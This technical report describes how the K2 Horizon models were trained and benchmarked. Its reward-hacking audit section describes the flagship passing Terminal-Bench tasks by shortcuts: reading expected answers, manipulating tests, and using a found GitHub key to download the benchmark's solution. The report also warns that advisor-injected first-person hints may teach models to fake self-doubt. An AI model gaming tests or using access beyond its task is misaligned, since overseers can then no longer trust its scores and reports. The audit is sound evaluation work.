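Questions about long documents are the simplest case. IFM gave the teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, only a few short passages, and it wrote a question about them and answered it. IFM then replaced the passages with the whole document, up to 512K tokens long. This trains K2 Horizon to find an answer in a long text, which the teacher did not have to do.

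IFM also made long coding sessions out of short ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through successive pull requests from one project, with a fresh context for each and a short summary of the earlier work. IFM then removed the summaries and joined the short sessions into one session of up to 27 requests.

The most ambitious technique uses an advisor, a second model that can see the reference solution and the hidden tests. The model attempting the task, called the solver, can see neither. Whenever the solver is about to submit, the advisor reviews its work. If something is missing, IFM's software discards the solver's draft and places a hint from the advisor at the start of the solver's next reasoning. The hint is written in the first person, as if the doubt were the solver's own, and may rely only on facts the solver can already see. The training record includes the revised response but omits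 the advisor's review.

The K2 Team ran the solver on 168,990 tasks. It solved 91,466 of them, or 54%, on its own. When it tried the remaining tasks again with the advisor, it solved another 31,954, which brought the total to 73%. The share solved rose most on one set of terminal tasks, from 30.5% to 66.9%, but it rose only 2.7 points on science and mathematics tasks, where the solver already did well.

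The advisor accounts for only part of the 19 points, because a second attempt without help would also have solved some of the failed tasks. Rerunning a sample of those tasks without the advisor would have measured this, but the K2 Team reports neither that test nor a comparison of models trained with and without the advised attempts.

Those attempts could also teach a model the wrong thing. The solver appears to doubt its work unprompted, but the doubt comes from an advisor that has seen the answer. A model trained on such records might learn to check its work more carefully, or it might learn only to write convincing doubts. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which the guiding model, like the solver, cannot see the reference solution or the tests. It is given only the next finding the solver should reach and an action that leads to it.

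### Reinforcement learning step by step

After mid-training, IFM made five copies of the flagship and trained each in one domain. The K2 Team calls these copies experts or specialists. They are complete models, unlike the small expert networks inside each layer.

The training method is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at a task with one another:

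1. The model attempts the same task $G$ times, between 8 and 128 depending on the domain.
2. A grader gives each attempt $i$ a score $r_i$.
3. The software works out how far each score is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

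If one attempt in a group of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If all four get the same score, there is nothing to compare and the software discards the group, so tasks that are far too easy or far too hard contribute nothing to training.

For step 4, the software calculates an average $S_i$ over the tokens of each attempt and combines these averages into a loss $L$, which it minimises across many tasks:

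$$S_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t} w_{i,t}\,\log p_\theta(x_{i,t}),\qquad L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,S_i$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $p_\theta(x_{i,t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token, given the task and the attempt so far. The first sum covers only the $n_i$ tokens that the model generated, because search results and program output are not its actions. Dividing by $n_i$ gives a long attempt the same total weight as a short one.

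The factor $w_{i,t}$ corrects for tokens generated by older versions of the model. Agentic attempts vary greatly in length, and waiting for the slowest would leave many chips idle, so for these tasks IFM kept generating attempts while it updated the model. Part of an attempt could therefore come from an older version. The factor is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it, capped at 2. IFM discarded attempts that contained tokens more than five versions old.

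When a sandbox crashed, IFM discarded the whole group, because a score of zero would have penalized the model for a failure it did not cause.

### What the five specialists learned

| Specialist | Training tasks | Scoring | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Questions that require several searches | A judge model compares the answer with the known one | 32 |
| Knowledge work | 5,600 office tasks | A judge model inspects the finished files | 32 |
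| Tool use | Requests in simulated services, some with a simulated user | Checks on the final database, plus a judge model | 128 |
| Scientific reasoning | 7,500 hard problems, mainly mathematics, science and code | Fixed rules, or a judge model where rules are not enough | 16 |
| Instruction following and abstention | 15,000 prompts | Programs that check each requirement, or a judge model | 8 |

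Half of the prompts in the last row are factual questions, and half of those are unanswerable, so the right response is "I don't know". On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.25. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0. This strongly favours caution, because a model that could not tell the two kinds apart would average 0.625 by always abstaining and at most 0.5 by always answering.

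The knowledge-work specialist improved the most during training, from an average task score of 69.3% to 80.3%. It also learned to write valid tool calls. At first, 32% of its attempts contained a malformed call or named a tool that did not exist, but after about 30 steps almost none did. Most of the gain came from more reliable performance on tasks the model could already solve sometimes. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, while the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%.

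The tool-use score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. The search score barely changed, from 47.6% to 47.9%, if attempts that ran out of context count as failures. Without those attempts, it rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but the share of attempts left out also grew, from 14% to 22%.

### Merging the specialists

IFM then had to combine the five models back into one. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) describe two main ways to apply reinforcement learning to several domains: train one model on a mixture of tasks, or train separate models and merge them. In mixed training, both skills and faults learned in one domain can carry over to another straight away. IFM chose separate training partly because different teams could work on different clusters with their own settings.

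The merging method, ISO-RAM, combines two existing techniques and takes a few minutes. The first, ISO-merger, comes from Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into three parts:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

$V$ and $U$ contain directions in the matrix's input and output, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ set how strongly the matrix scales each one. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly rotates these directions. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the change in singular values was about 2% as large as the total change in the weights, compared with 32% for supervised fine-tuning. The model kept most of its gains when they restored the original singular values. The small change in singular values may not be specific to reinforcement learning, because they also calculated that a random change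 to the weights of the same size would disturb the singular values about as little.

ISO-merger therefore keeps the original singular values, $\Sigma_0$, and adds up the specialists' changes in direction:

$$U_\star = \operatorname{polar}\!\Big(U_0+\sum_i c_i\,\Delta U_i\Big),\qquad V_\star = \operatorname{polar}\!\Big(V_0+\sum_i c_i\,\Delta V_i\Big),\qquad W_\star = U_\star\Sigma_0V_\star^{\top}$$

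$\Delta U_i$ and $\Delta V_i$ are the changes in specialist $i$. The coefficients $c_i$ keep a change shared by several specialists from being counted repeatedly, and "polar" makes the directions perpendicular again. When the K2 Team checked the main assumption on the flagship, rebuilding a specialist's matrices with the original singular values lost a median of only 1.4% of its update.

The second technique, RAM, works on individual numbers:

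$$W_{\star,j} = W_{0,j} + \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{i\in A_j}\left(W_{i,j}-W_{0,j}\right)$$

$A_j$ is the set of specialists that changed number $j$ by more than 0.00001. If none did, the number keeps its original value. Suppose only the search specialist raised number $j$, by 0.003. An ordinary average over five specialists would shrink the change to 0.0006, but RAM keeps all of it.

IFM used ISO-merger for the attention matrices and shared experts, which process every token and so change in every specialist. It used RAM for the rest, including the routed experts. RAM covers about 98% of the flagship's parameters, but the other 2% makes up nearly a third of those active for each token.

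The table follows the flagship through post-training. All scores are percentages, and a dash means that the team reports no comparable score.

| Test | After mid-training | Specialist | Merged model | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
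| IFBench (precise instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | – |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | – | 46.1 | 70.2 |

The merge worked well. The merged model kept about two thirds of the specialist's gain on τ³-Banking and nearly all of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, and it beat the specialists on their other tests. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, which had no specialist. But the K2 Team does not compare ISO-RAM with a plain average of the five models or with mixed training, so the results show that merging works at this size, but not that ISO-RAM is the best method.

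IFM trained the small models in a similar way, but also trained coding specialists. Coding training worked better when it started from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics. Training the 0.9B model on mathematics alone made its outputs collapse into a narrow range, so IFM alternated mathematics with coding.

### The final supervised stage

After the merge, IFM trained the flagship on another 330 billion tokens of examples, mainly from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first 280 billion tokens included failed attempts. For the last 50 billion, IFM lowered the learning rate and trained the model again on only the correct attempts.

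On four of the six measures with a score at every stage, this round added more than reinforcement learning and merging together. It took about 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 for reinforcement learning. IFM did not train a flagship without reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how much the supervised round depended on that earlier stage. However, IFM fine-tuned the 36B-A4B straight after mid-training, without reinforcement learning. That model scores 58.6% on Terminal-Bench and 26.8% on τ³-Banking, well above the merged flagship, which has five times as many active parameters. Supervised examples alone can therefore produce most of these skills, so the lack of reinforcement learning is a weaker explanation for why the 32B trails Qwen3.8 27B by so much.

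The K2 Team ran Terminal-Bench through a program called Terminus-2 and traced how the flagship's behavior changed between training stages. After mid-training, the model got stuck in 12.9% of attempts, repeatedly sending interrupt commands to an unresponsive terminal. The rate was still 11.6% after the merge but fell below 1% after the supervised stage, in which the model learned to wait. In the new examples, the teachers waited in 70% of the turns after the screen had failed to change. The terminal data from the last stage of mid-training contained 446 such turns, none of which included a wait.

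Part of the Terminal-Bench gain comes from familiarity with the terminal program, Terminus-2. It rejects responses in the wrong format, and the supervised examples included sessions recorded with it. Rejections fell from 3.26 per attempt in the merged model to 0.11 in the released one. With a different terminal program, the flagship should still be able to wait, but it may not show the full improvement from 46% to 70%.

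## How capable is the 375B model?

When the 375B-A23B came out, it was one of the better open-weight models for tasks that involve tools, and it used unusually few active parameters. But GLM-5.2, the strongest open rival in IFM's own comparison, beat it on most tests, and the leading closed models were much further ahead. On the flagship's download page, IFM claims "frontier-class agentic performance", which is more than these scores support.

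### Scores against other models

The table compares the flagship with four open-weight models and two closed ones from OpenAI. GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3 come from the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, and Inkling comes from the American company Thinking Machines. GDPval-AA is a rating, and all other scores are percentages. A dash means IFM gives no score.

| Test | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Inkling | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra |
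|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work that ends in finished files) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,380 | 1,162 | 1,234 | 1,569 | 1,503 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service at a simulated bank) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 14.2 | 29.1 | 31.1 | 28.7 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (long tasks with many tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 45.5 | 67.5 | 64.8 |
| AutomationBench (workflows across business apps) | 25.3 | 26.2 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
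| Apex-Agents (long assignments in professional services) | 24.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 28.6 | 25.4 |
| MCPMark (tools connected through the MCP standard) | 67.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 72.8 | – | 83.5 | 44.4 | 77.1 | 83.3 | – |
| WildClawBench (open-ended everyday tasks) | 50.9 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 34.2 | 52.3 | 50.4 | 60.0 |
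| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks in a terminal) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 53.9 | 55.1 | 80.9 | 75.7 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 52.5 | 50.1 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about a whole code base) | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | – | 25.5 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (repairs to software projects) | 42.6 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 38.7 | 43.1 | 48.8 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
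| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 76.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 73.3 |
| AA-Omniscience, correct answers | 23.0 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 74.7 | 73.7 | 81.6 | 70.3 | 32.3 | 7.4 | 10.2 |

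Among the five open-weight models, the flagship comes first on two of the 18 measures and second on eight. It beats Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has more than twice as many active parameters, on all 17 measures where both have scores. It leads MiniMax M3, which has about as many active parameters, on ten measures and trails it on eight. GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, beats the flagship on 14 of 17 measures.

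GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model with rating $R_a$ should win a comparison with a model rated $R_b$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

Judges should therefore prefer the flagship's work to GLM-5.2's about 42% of the time and to Nemotron's about 83% of the time.

The flagship is weakest in science. It trails GLM-5.2 by nine points on Humanity's Last Exam and scores less than half of GLM-5.2's score on CritPt. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is more likely due to training than to size, because MiniMax M3 scores 39.0% on it with 428 billion parameters, not many more than the flagship has.

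### Which rivals IFM chose

IFM also describes the flagship as "competitive with closed frontier models". It leads GPT-5.6 Luna on four of 17 measures and GPT-5.6 Terra on four of 15, and beats both on τ³-Banking. But OpenAI had a higher-ranked model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the scores for Terra come from its "high" reasoning setting. Terra scores 34 points at that setting and 42 at its maximum on a later version of Artificial Analysis's overall index. IFM used scores at the maximum setting for GLM-5.2 and Luna, and ran its own model at the setting it recommends for every request.

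The K2 Team's claim about open models depends even more on the choice of rivals. The team calls the flagship the strongest or second-strongest open-weight model on most agentic and coding tests at the time of release, and in its table this is true of eight out of 12. However, the table omits Qwen3.8 27B, which the team included in its comparison for the 32B. That model beats the flagship on τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, so adding it would push the flagship into third place on both and lower the count to six. The table also omits Kimi K3, which IFM used as a teacher, and adding it could lower the count further.

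### How IFM ran the tests

Nine of the tests, from GDPval-AA to AA-Omniscience, belonged to the Artificial Analysis index at launch, and IFM followed that company's procedure for them. IFM used Artificial Analysis's scores for the rivals where they existed and otherwise ran the models itself. On BrowseComp, however, the rivals' scores come from their developers, who each used their own search program.

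The flagship ranks first on two tests, both outside the index, so the rivals' scores probably come from IFM's own runs. This doesn't suggest the comparisons were unfair, but no outside tester has confirmed the results. The margins are also small. On Toolathlon-Verified, the flagship leads GLM-5.2 by about six of the 108 tasks and Terra by about half a task.

The number of tasks and attempts varies a lot:

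| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified | 108 | 3 | At most 100 steps |
| Apex-Agents | 420 | 1 | Text-only tasks; Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
| MCPMark | 129 | 1 | Software condenses the record at 128K tokens |
| WildClawBench | 29 | 3 | English text-only tasks; GPT-5.4 as judge |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 8 | Terminus-2 as the terminal program |

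WildClawBench has only 29 tasks, so the flagship's half-point lead over Luna there is too small to show which model is better. On SWE-Atlas-QnA and SWE-bench Pro, IFM cut off the agent's internet access, which stops it from looking up the real fix. These scores therefore can't be compared with those from other developers' runs that allowed internet access.

### Knowing when not to answer

AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and allows a model to decline. The non-hallucination score is the share of questions a model declined, out of those it did not answer correctly. From the two scores, one can estimate what happened to every 100 questions:

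| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23 | 19 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43 | 53 | 4 |

The flagship's non-hallucination score is high because it declines to answer most of the questions it would get wrong. The K2 Team credits "strong factual grounding", but the flagship answers about half as many questions correctly as Luna does. Post-training made it decline more often but hardly changed its accuracy. Declining is an advantage for people who rely on the answers without checking them, but people who can check them would get more correct answers from Luna.

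### Long documents

After the third stage of mid-training, the 375B model averaged 90.7% on RULER with texts of 128K tokens. This is a good result, but it comes from before post-training and covers only a quarter of the advertised 512K context length.

No published score measures the finished model's accuracy on texts near 512K, so it is worth testing the model before relying on that length. MCPMark condenses the record when it reaches 128K, and on BrowseComp, IFM's program discarded earlier search results when the context reached 95K. The Toolathlon runs allowed the full 512K, but the K2 Team does not report how much of it the model used. One of IFM's sample commands for starting the flagship, like the one for the 7B, sets the context limit at 128K.

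### How terminal work changed during training

The K2 Team examined the flagship most closely on Terminal-Bench 2.1, comparing full records of attempts from successive checkpoints. The team counted an attempt as stuck if at least five turns in a row contained a command to interrupt, exit or kill a program.

Supervised fine-tuning ended nearly all of these loops, but reinforcement learning had already changed how the model behaved inside them. After mid-training, 61.8% of the turns within a loop exactly repeated the previous turn's commands. The merged model got stuck almost as often, but only 0.3% of its turns within a loop were exact repeats.

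The model's reasoning had the same problem. The K2 Team measured the share of word pairs in each block of reasoning that had also appeared in the previous block. After mid-training, this share was 53% inside loops and 19% elsewhere. In 57 attempts, the model repeated whole blocks word for word, up to 76 times in a row. Reinforcement learning brought the share inside loops down to the level outside them, and the first part of fine-tuning reduced the overall share to 3.8%.

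The released model also needs fewer turns, averaging 24.9 per attempt, down from 43.6 after mid-training. It spends more of its file operations on reading (55%, up from 42%) and fewer of its turns on checks such as running tests (11.7%, down from 17.4%). With shorter attempts as well, it went from about eight checks per attempt to about three. The K2 Team points out that fewer checks need not mean less careful ones, and two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, spend a similar share of their turns on checking. Those two solve 80.4% and 78.2% of the tasks in fewer than half as many turns.

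Newer models are further ahead. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a ranking by the independent testing company Vals AI, had Claude Opus 5.5 first on 1 October with 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra second with 87.3%. Both used the same terminal program that IFM used. Vals AI has since replaced the test with a harder version.

### The reward-hacking audit

The K2 Team audited the 712 attempts behind the flagship's Terminal-Bench score to find out how often it had passed a test without doing the task properly. Of those attempts, 500 had passed. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the flagship had solved the task itself in each pass or exploited something in its environment, based on the full record of the attempt, the task, the reference solution and the test output. The method came from Artificial Analysis.

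The judge flagged 24 passes, or 4.8%, on ten of the 89 tasks.

| Shortcut | Passes |
|---|---|
| Reading the expected answer in the task's setup files | 8 |
| Copying the fix from the public project on which the task is based | 5 |
| Using correct results left in the supplied files, such as the project's history | 5 |
| Downloading the benchmark's own solution | 4 |
| Manipulating the test | 2 |

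One task was to recover records from a damaged database. When the agent opened the database, the software deleted the encrypted log that held the missing data. The agent concluded that recovery was impossible, then noticed a GitHub access key in the sandbox and used it to look for the task online. It found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded a fresh copy of the log, decrypted it and recovered all 11 records. Its reasoning at that point includes the word "Jackpot!", which appears in four of the 500 passes. The judge flagged all four.

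IFM puts GitHub keys in its sandboxes, which probably made this shortcut easier. The shortcut is a problem because the score is supposed to measure whether the model can recover the data. In an ordinary job, finding a fresh copy of a lost file online might be the right thing to do.

Counting the flagged passes as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. The flagship would still lead MiniMax M3, which scored 65.2%, but by 1.7 points instead of 5.0. M3's attempts did not go through the same audit. The true rate of shortcuts could be higher or lower, since the K2 Team used one judge model and mentions no human check of its verdicts.

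Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent and the tests in separate containers, which blocks many ways to tamper with a test. It still allows internet access but tells agents not to search for solutions, which its makers describe as surprisingly effective. This instruction is meant to prevent what happened in the nine passes in the audit that relied on copied fixes or downloaded solutions.

### Finding errors in mathematics papers

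The K2 Team also built a benchmark, MathErrataBench, to measure how well models review research mathematics. It contains 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known errors. Most of the errors come from corrections that the papers' authors made in later versions. A model receives an uncorrected paper and lists the problems it finds, with the location, type and severity of each. GPT-5.6 Luna then decides which of the known errors the list includes.

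One paper, for example, states in a theorem that a method's error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, but working out the formula gives only the third power. Nearly a third of the errors are overclaims like this, in theorems or in the surrounding text. Forty-seven of the errors are serious, meaning that a full repair would require an essentially new proof or a major loss of content.

| Model | All errors found (%) | Serious errors found (%) | Found and described exactly (%) | Papers with every error found (%) |
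|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4 | 95.7 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 83.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8 | 80.9 | 30.1 | 24.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 26.4 | 16.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5 | 89.4 | 25.2 | 17.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8 | 68.1 | 26.5 | 17.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 36.8 | 63.8 | 19.5 | 14.0 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 35.7 | 55.3 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5 | 57.4 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
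| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7 | 57.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6 | 53.2 | 9.6 | 6.0 |

The flagship ranks eighth of 11 models. The K2 Team emphasises that, without any training for this task, it nearly matches MiMo, a model with about a trillion parameters. It does worse on serious errors, finding 26 of 47, one fewer than each of the two models just below it in the table. Only Gemini found fewer. It is also weak on overclaims in the text and on faulty algorithms, finding about a quarter of each, compared with 41% of the errors in formal results.

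A major flaw in the benchmark, which the K2 Team acknowledges, is that it doesn't penalize false alarms. This gives an advantage to models that report more problems. GPT-6 Astra listed about 15 per paper and the others only two to seven, so its lead may come partly from reporting more. A referee would want to know how many of the 15 were real. Each model had only one try per paper, and three of the closed ones, including Sol and Fable 5.1, ran at medium effort, so they could probably do better. The results are still believable as evidence of the flagship's weakness, since IFM had no reason to design a test on which its own model does badly.

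### The Artificial Analysis index

The best outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score. In its launch-day post, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the 375B model 47 points, 30 more than its predecessor, and noted "relatively strong agentic performance".

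This total is consistent with IFM's own figures. A plain average of the nine tests in that version of the index comes to about 50 for the flagship, 54 for GLM-5.2 and 53 for Luna, compared with official totals of 47, 53 and 52. For this average, the Elo rating was converted to a percentage and the two AA-Omniscience scores were averaged into one. The official index weights the tests differently, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no reason to think IFM inflated its scores.

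The 30-point gain is real, but it partly reflects what the index measured. Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index towards agentic tasks in June, and IFM had not trained its earlier models for these. This put the predecessor, presumably K2 Think V2, at a disadvantage that had little to do with its knowledge or reasoning.

Two weeks before the launch, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, the same as Luna and one point less than GLM-5.2. That is five points more than the flagship, although Qwen3.8 27B has a fourteenth of the total parameters and needs far less memory. As a dense model, it uses slightly more parameters per token than the flagship. At the top of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs K2-V2* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 63, so the flagship was 16 points behind a leading closed model on the day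 it came out.

### Scores since the launch

The score of 47 is no longer comparable with current scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index on 4 September, the day after the launch, and has since replaced most of the tests with harder ones, which lowered all models' scores. By late October, it listed the flagship at 31, well above the median of 18 for large open-weight models. The flagship generated 130 million tokens in the tests, slightly fewer than the median of 140 million, so its score was not the result of unusually long reasoning.

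| Index version | K2 Horizon 375B | K2-V2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (launch) | 47 | 14 | Qwen3.8 27B 52; GLM-5.2 53; Claude Opus 5 63 |
| 4.3.2 (October) | 31 | 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra 42; Kimi K3 44; GPT-5.6 Sol 47 |
| 5.0 (November) | Probably 18 | – | Mistral Large 4 26; Claude Fable 5.1 50 |

The scores for Sol and Kimi K3 come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs K2-V2* and *Kimi K3 (Max)*, respectively. Kimi K3 was one of the flagship's main teachers. Imitation brought the flagship closer to it, but Kimi K3 still has a large lead of 13 points.

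The November figure of 18 is less certain. It comes from ApX's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B*, a page in a model directory that copies scores from Artificial Analysis and does not name the index version. It also equals the October median, so a copying error is possible. ApX ranks the flagship 151st on the overall index but 41st on a separate index of agentic tasks, which fits the model's strengths.

If the score of 18 is right, the 375B model is eight points behind Mistral Large 4, a larger open-weight model released in late October. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on version 5.0. Even Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model released in November, scores 20 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

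Part of the drop may come from the new choice of tests. Artificial Analysis removed τ³-Banking, where the flagship had one of its better results, and coding and science now make up half of the index. Some tests now contain images. Models that accept images receive them, while text-only models like the flagship receive only extracted text.

By December, the flagship was far behind the frontier on any version of the index. Claude Fable 5.2 led in November, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. The older Fable 5.1 had 50 points, nearly three times the flagship's probable score. Moonshot AI has also replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro, so the flagship's gap to the best open-weight models has probably grown too.

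## How capable are the three smallest models?

At launch, MBZUAI claimed that the 0.9B, 3.7B and 7B models had set a "new state of the art" at their sizes. In the K2 Team's own comparisons, each of the three comes first on most tests and second on all the others. They are strongest on agentic tasks and programming, and weaker on general knowledge and science. Some more specific launch claims, such as that the 7B is the best model under 10 billion parameters, go beyond these results.

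### The 7B and the 3.7B

The competing models in the first table come from Alibaba (Qwen), Google (Gemma) and IBM (Granite). All scores are percentages, and a dash means the K2 Team gives no score.

| Test | K2 Horizon 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.2 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.4 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 30.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| τ³-Banking | 25.8 | 7.0 | 7.6 | – |
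| BFCL v4 (calling tools correctly) | 67.0 | 65.7 | 48.4 | 60.5 |
| SciCode | 33.6 | 27.5 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 72.7 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 14.9 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.6 | 80.6 | 63.1 | 75.3 |
| AA-LCR | 68.0 | 65.3 | 43.3 | 61.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.2 | 88.0 | 90.6 | 79.6 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 77.8 | 65.7 | 66.5 | 63.1 |

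The 3.7B has two further rivals, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and an open-weight model called G9v3.

| Test | K2 Horizon 3.7B | Qwen3.5 4B | Granite 4.2 3B | G9v3 3B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 16.4 | 1.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.7 | 25.8 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| τ³-Banking | 17.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | – | – |
| BFCL v4 | 64.6 | 55.7 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 36.8 |
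| SciCode | 25.8 | 16.1 | 24.9 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 64.5 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 49.1 | 59.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.9 | 77.1 | 55.9 | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| AA-LCR | 58.0 | 61.0 | 24.3 | 40.7 | 17.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 80.2 | 59.6 | 54.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 75.2 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 |

The 7B and 3.7B models have their widest leads on SWE-bench Verified, where the 7B is 21.6 points ahead of the runner-up and the 3.7B is 24.4 points ahead. The 3.7B also beats all of the 7B's larger rivals on that test and on Terminal-Bench. The K2 Team blocked internet access during SWE-bench Verified, so the models could not download the real fixes, but the mid-training documents made from GitHub pull requests may have contained some of them. Exposure to those fixes cannot fully explain the models' agentic scores, because both models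 also lead by wide margins on τ³-Banking, a customer-service test.

Two other models under 10 billion parameters beat the 7B on three tests, although MBZUAI called it the best model of that size. Granite 4.2 8B is nearly tied with it, leading by half a point or less on AIME and LiveCodeBench, but Qwen3.5 9B leads by five points on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5 4B, which has a backbone of 3.9 billion parameters, beats the 3.7B by eight points on GPQA Diamond, although MBZUAI described the 3.7B's reasoning as the best under 4 billion parameters. The 3.7B is under 4 billion only if its vocabulary tables aren't counted.

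These comparisons also include few models for a claim about the state of the art. Qwen3.5 is an older series than the Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 models in the K2 Team's comparisons of mid-sized models, although Alibaba may not have released newer models this small.

IFM reported that the 7B scored 59.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 54.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 53.5% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. That lead would be remarkable for a model of this size, but IFM warned that the other developers may have used different search programs, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

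The 3.7B and 7B share a training corpus, so comparing their scores gives an idea of what a larger model gains. The 7B, whose backbone is nearly twice as large, scores ten points higher on AA-LCR and eight points higher on τ³-Banking, but slightly lower on AIME 2026.

### The comparison with Qwen3.5 before post-training

The K2 Team also tested the models at the end of mid-training, against both the base and the finished versions of Qwen3.5.

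| Test | 7B after mid-training | Qwen3.5 9B, finished | Qwen3.5 9B, base | 0.9B after mid-training | Qwen3.5 0.8B, finished | Qwen3.5 0.8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 44.4 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.7 | 82.3 | 80.7 | 40.3 | 42.3 | 36.5 |
| BBH | 87.8 | 91.6 | 81.0 | 43.8 | 37.8 | 23.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.9 | 80.5 | 75.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 27.6 |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 53.1 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
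| AIME 2026 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
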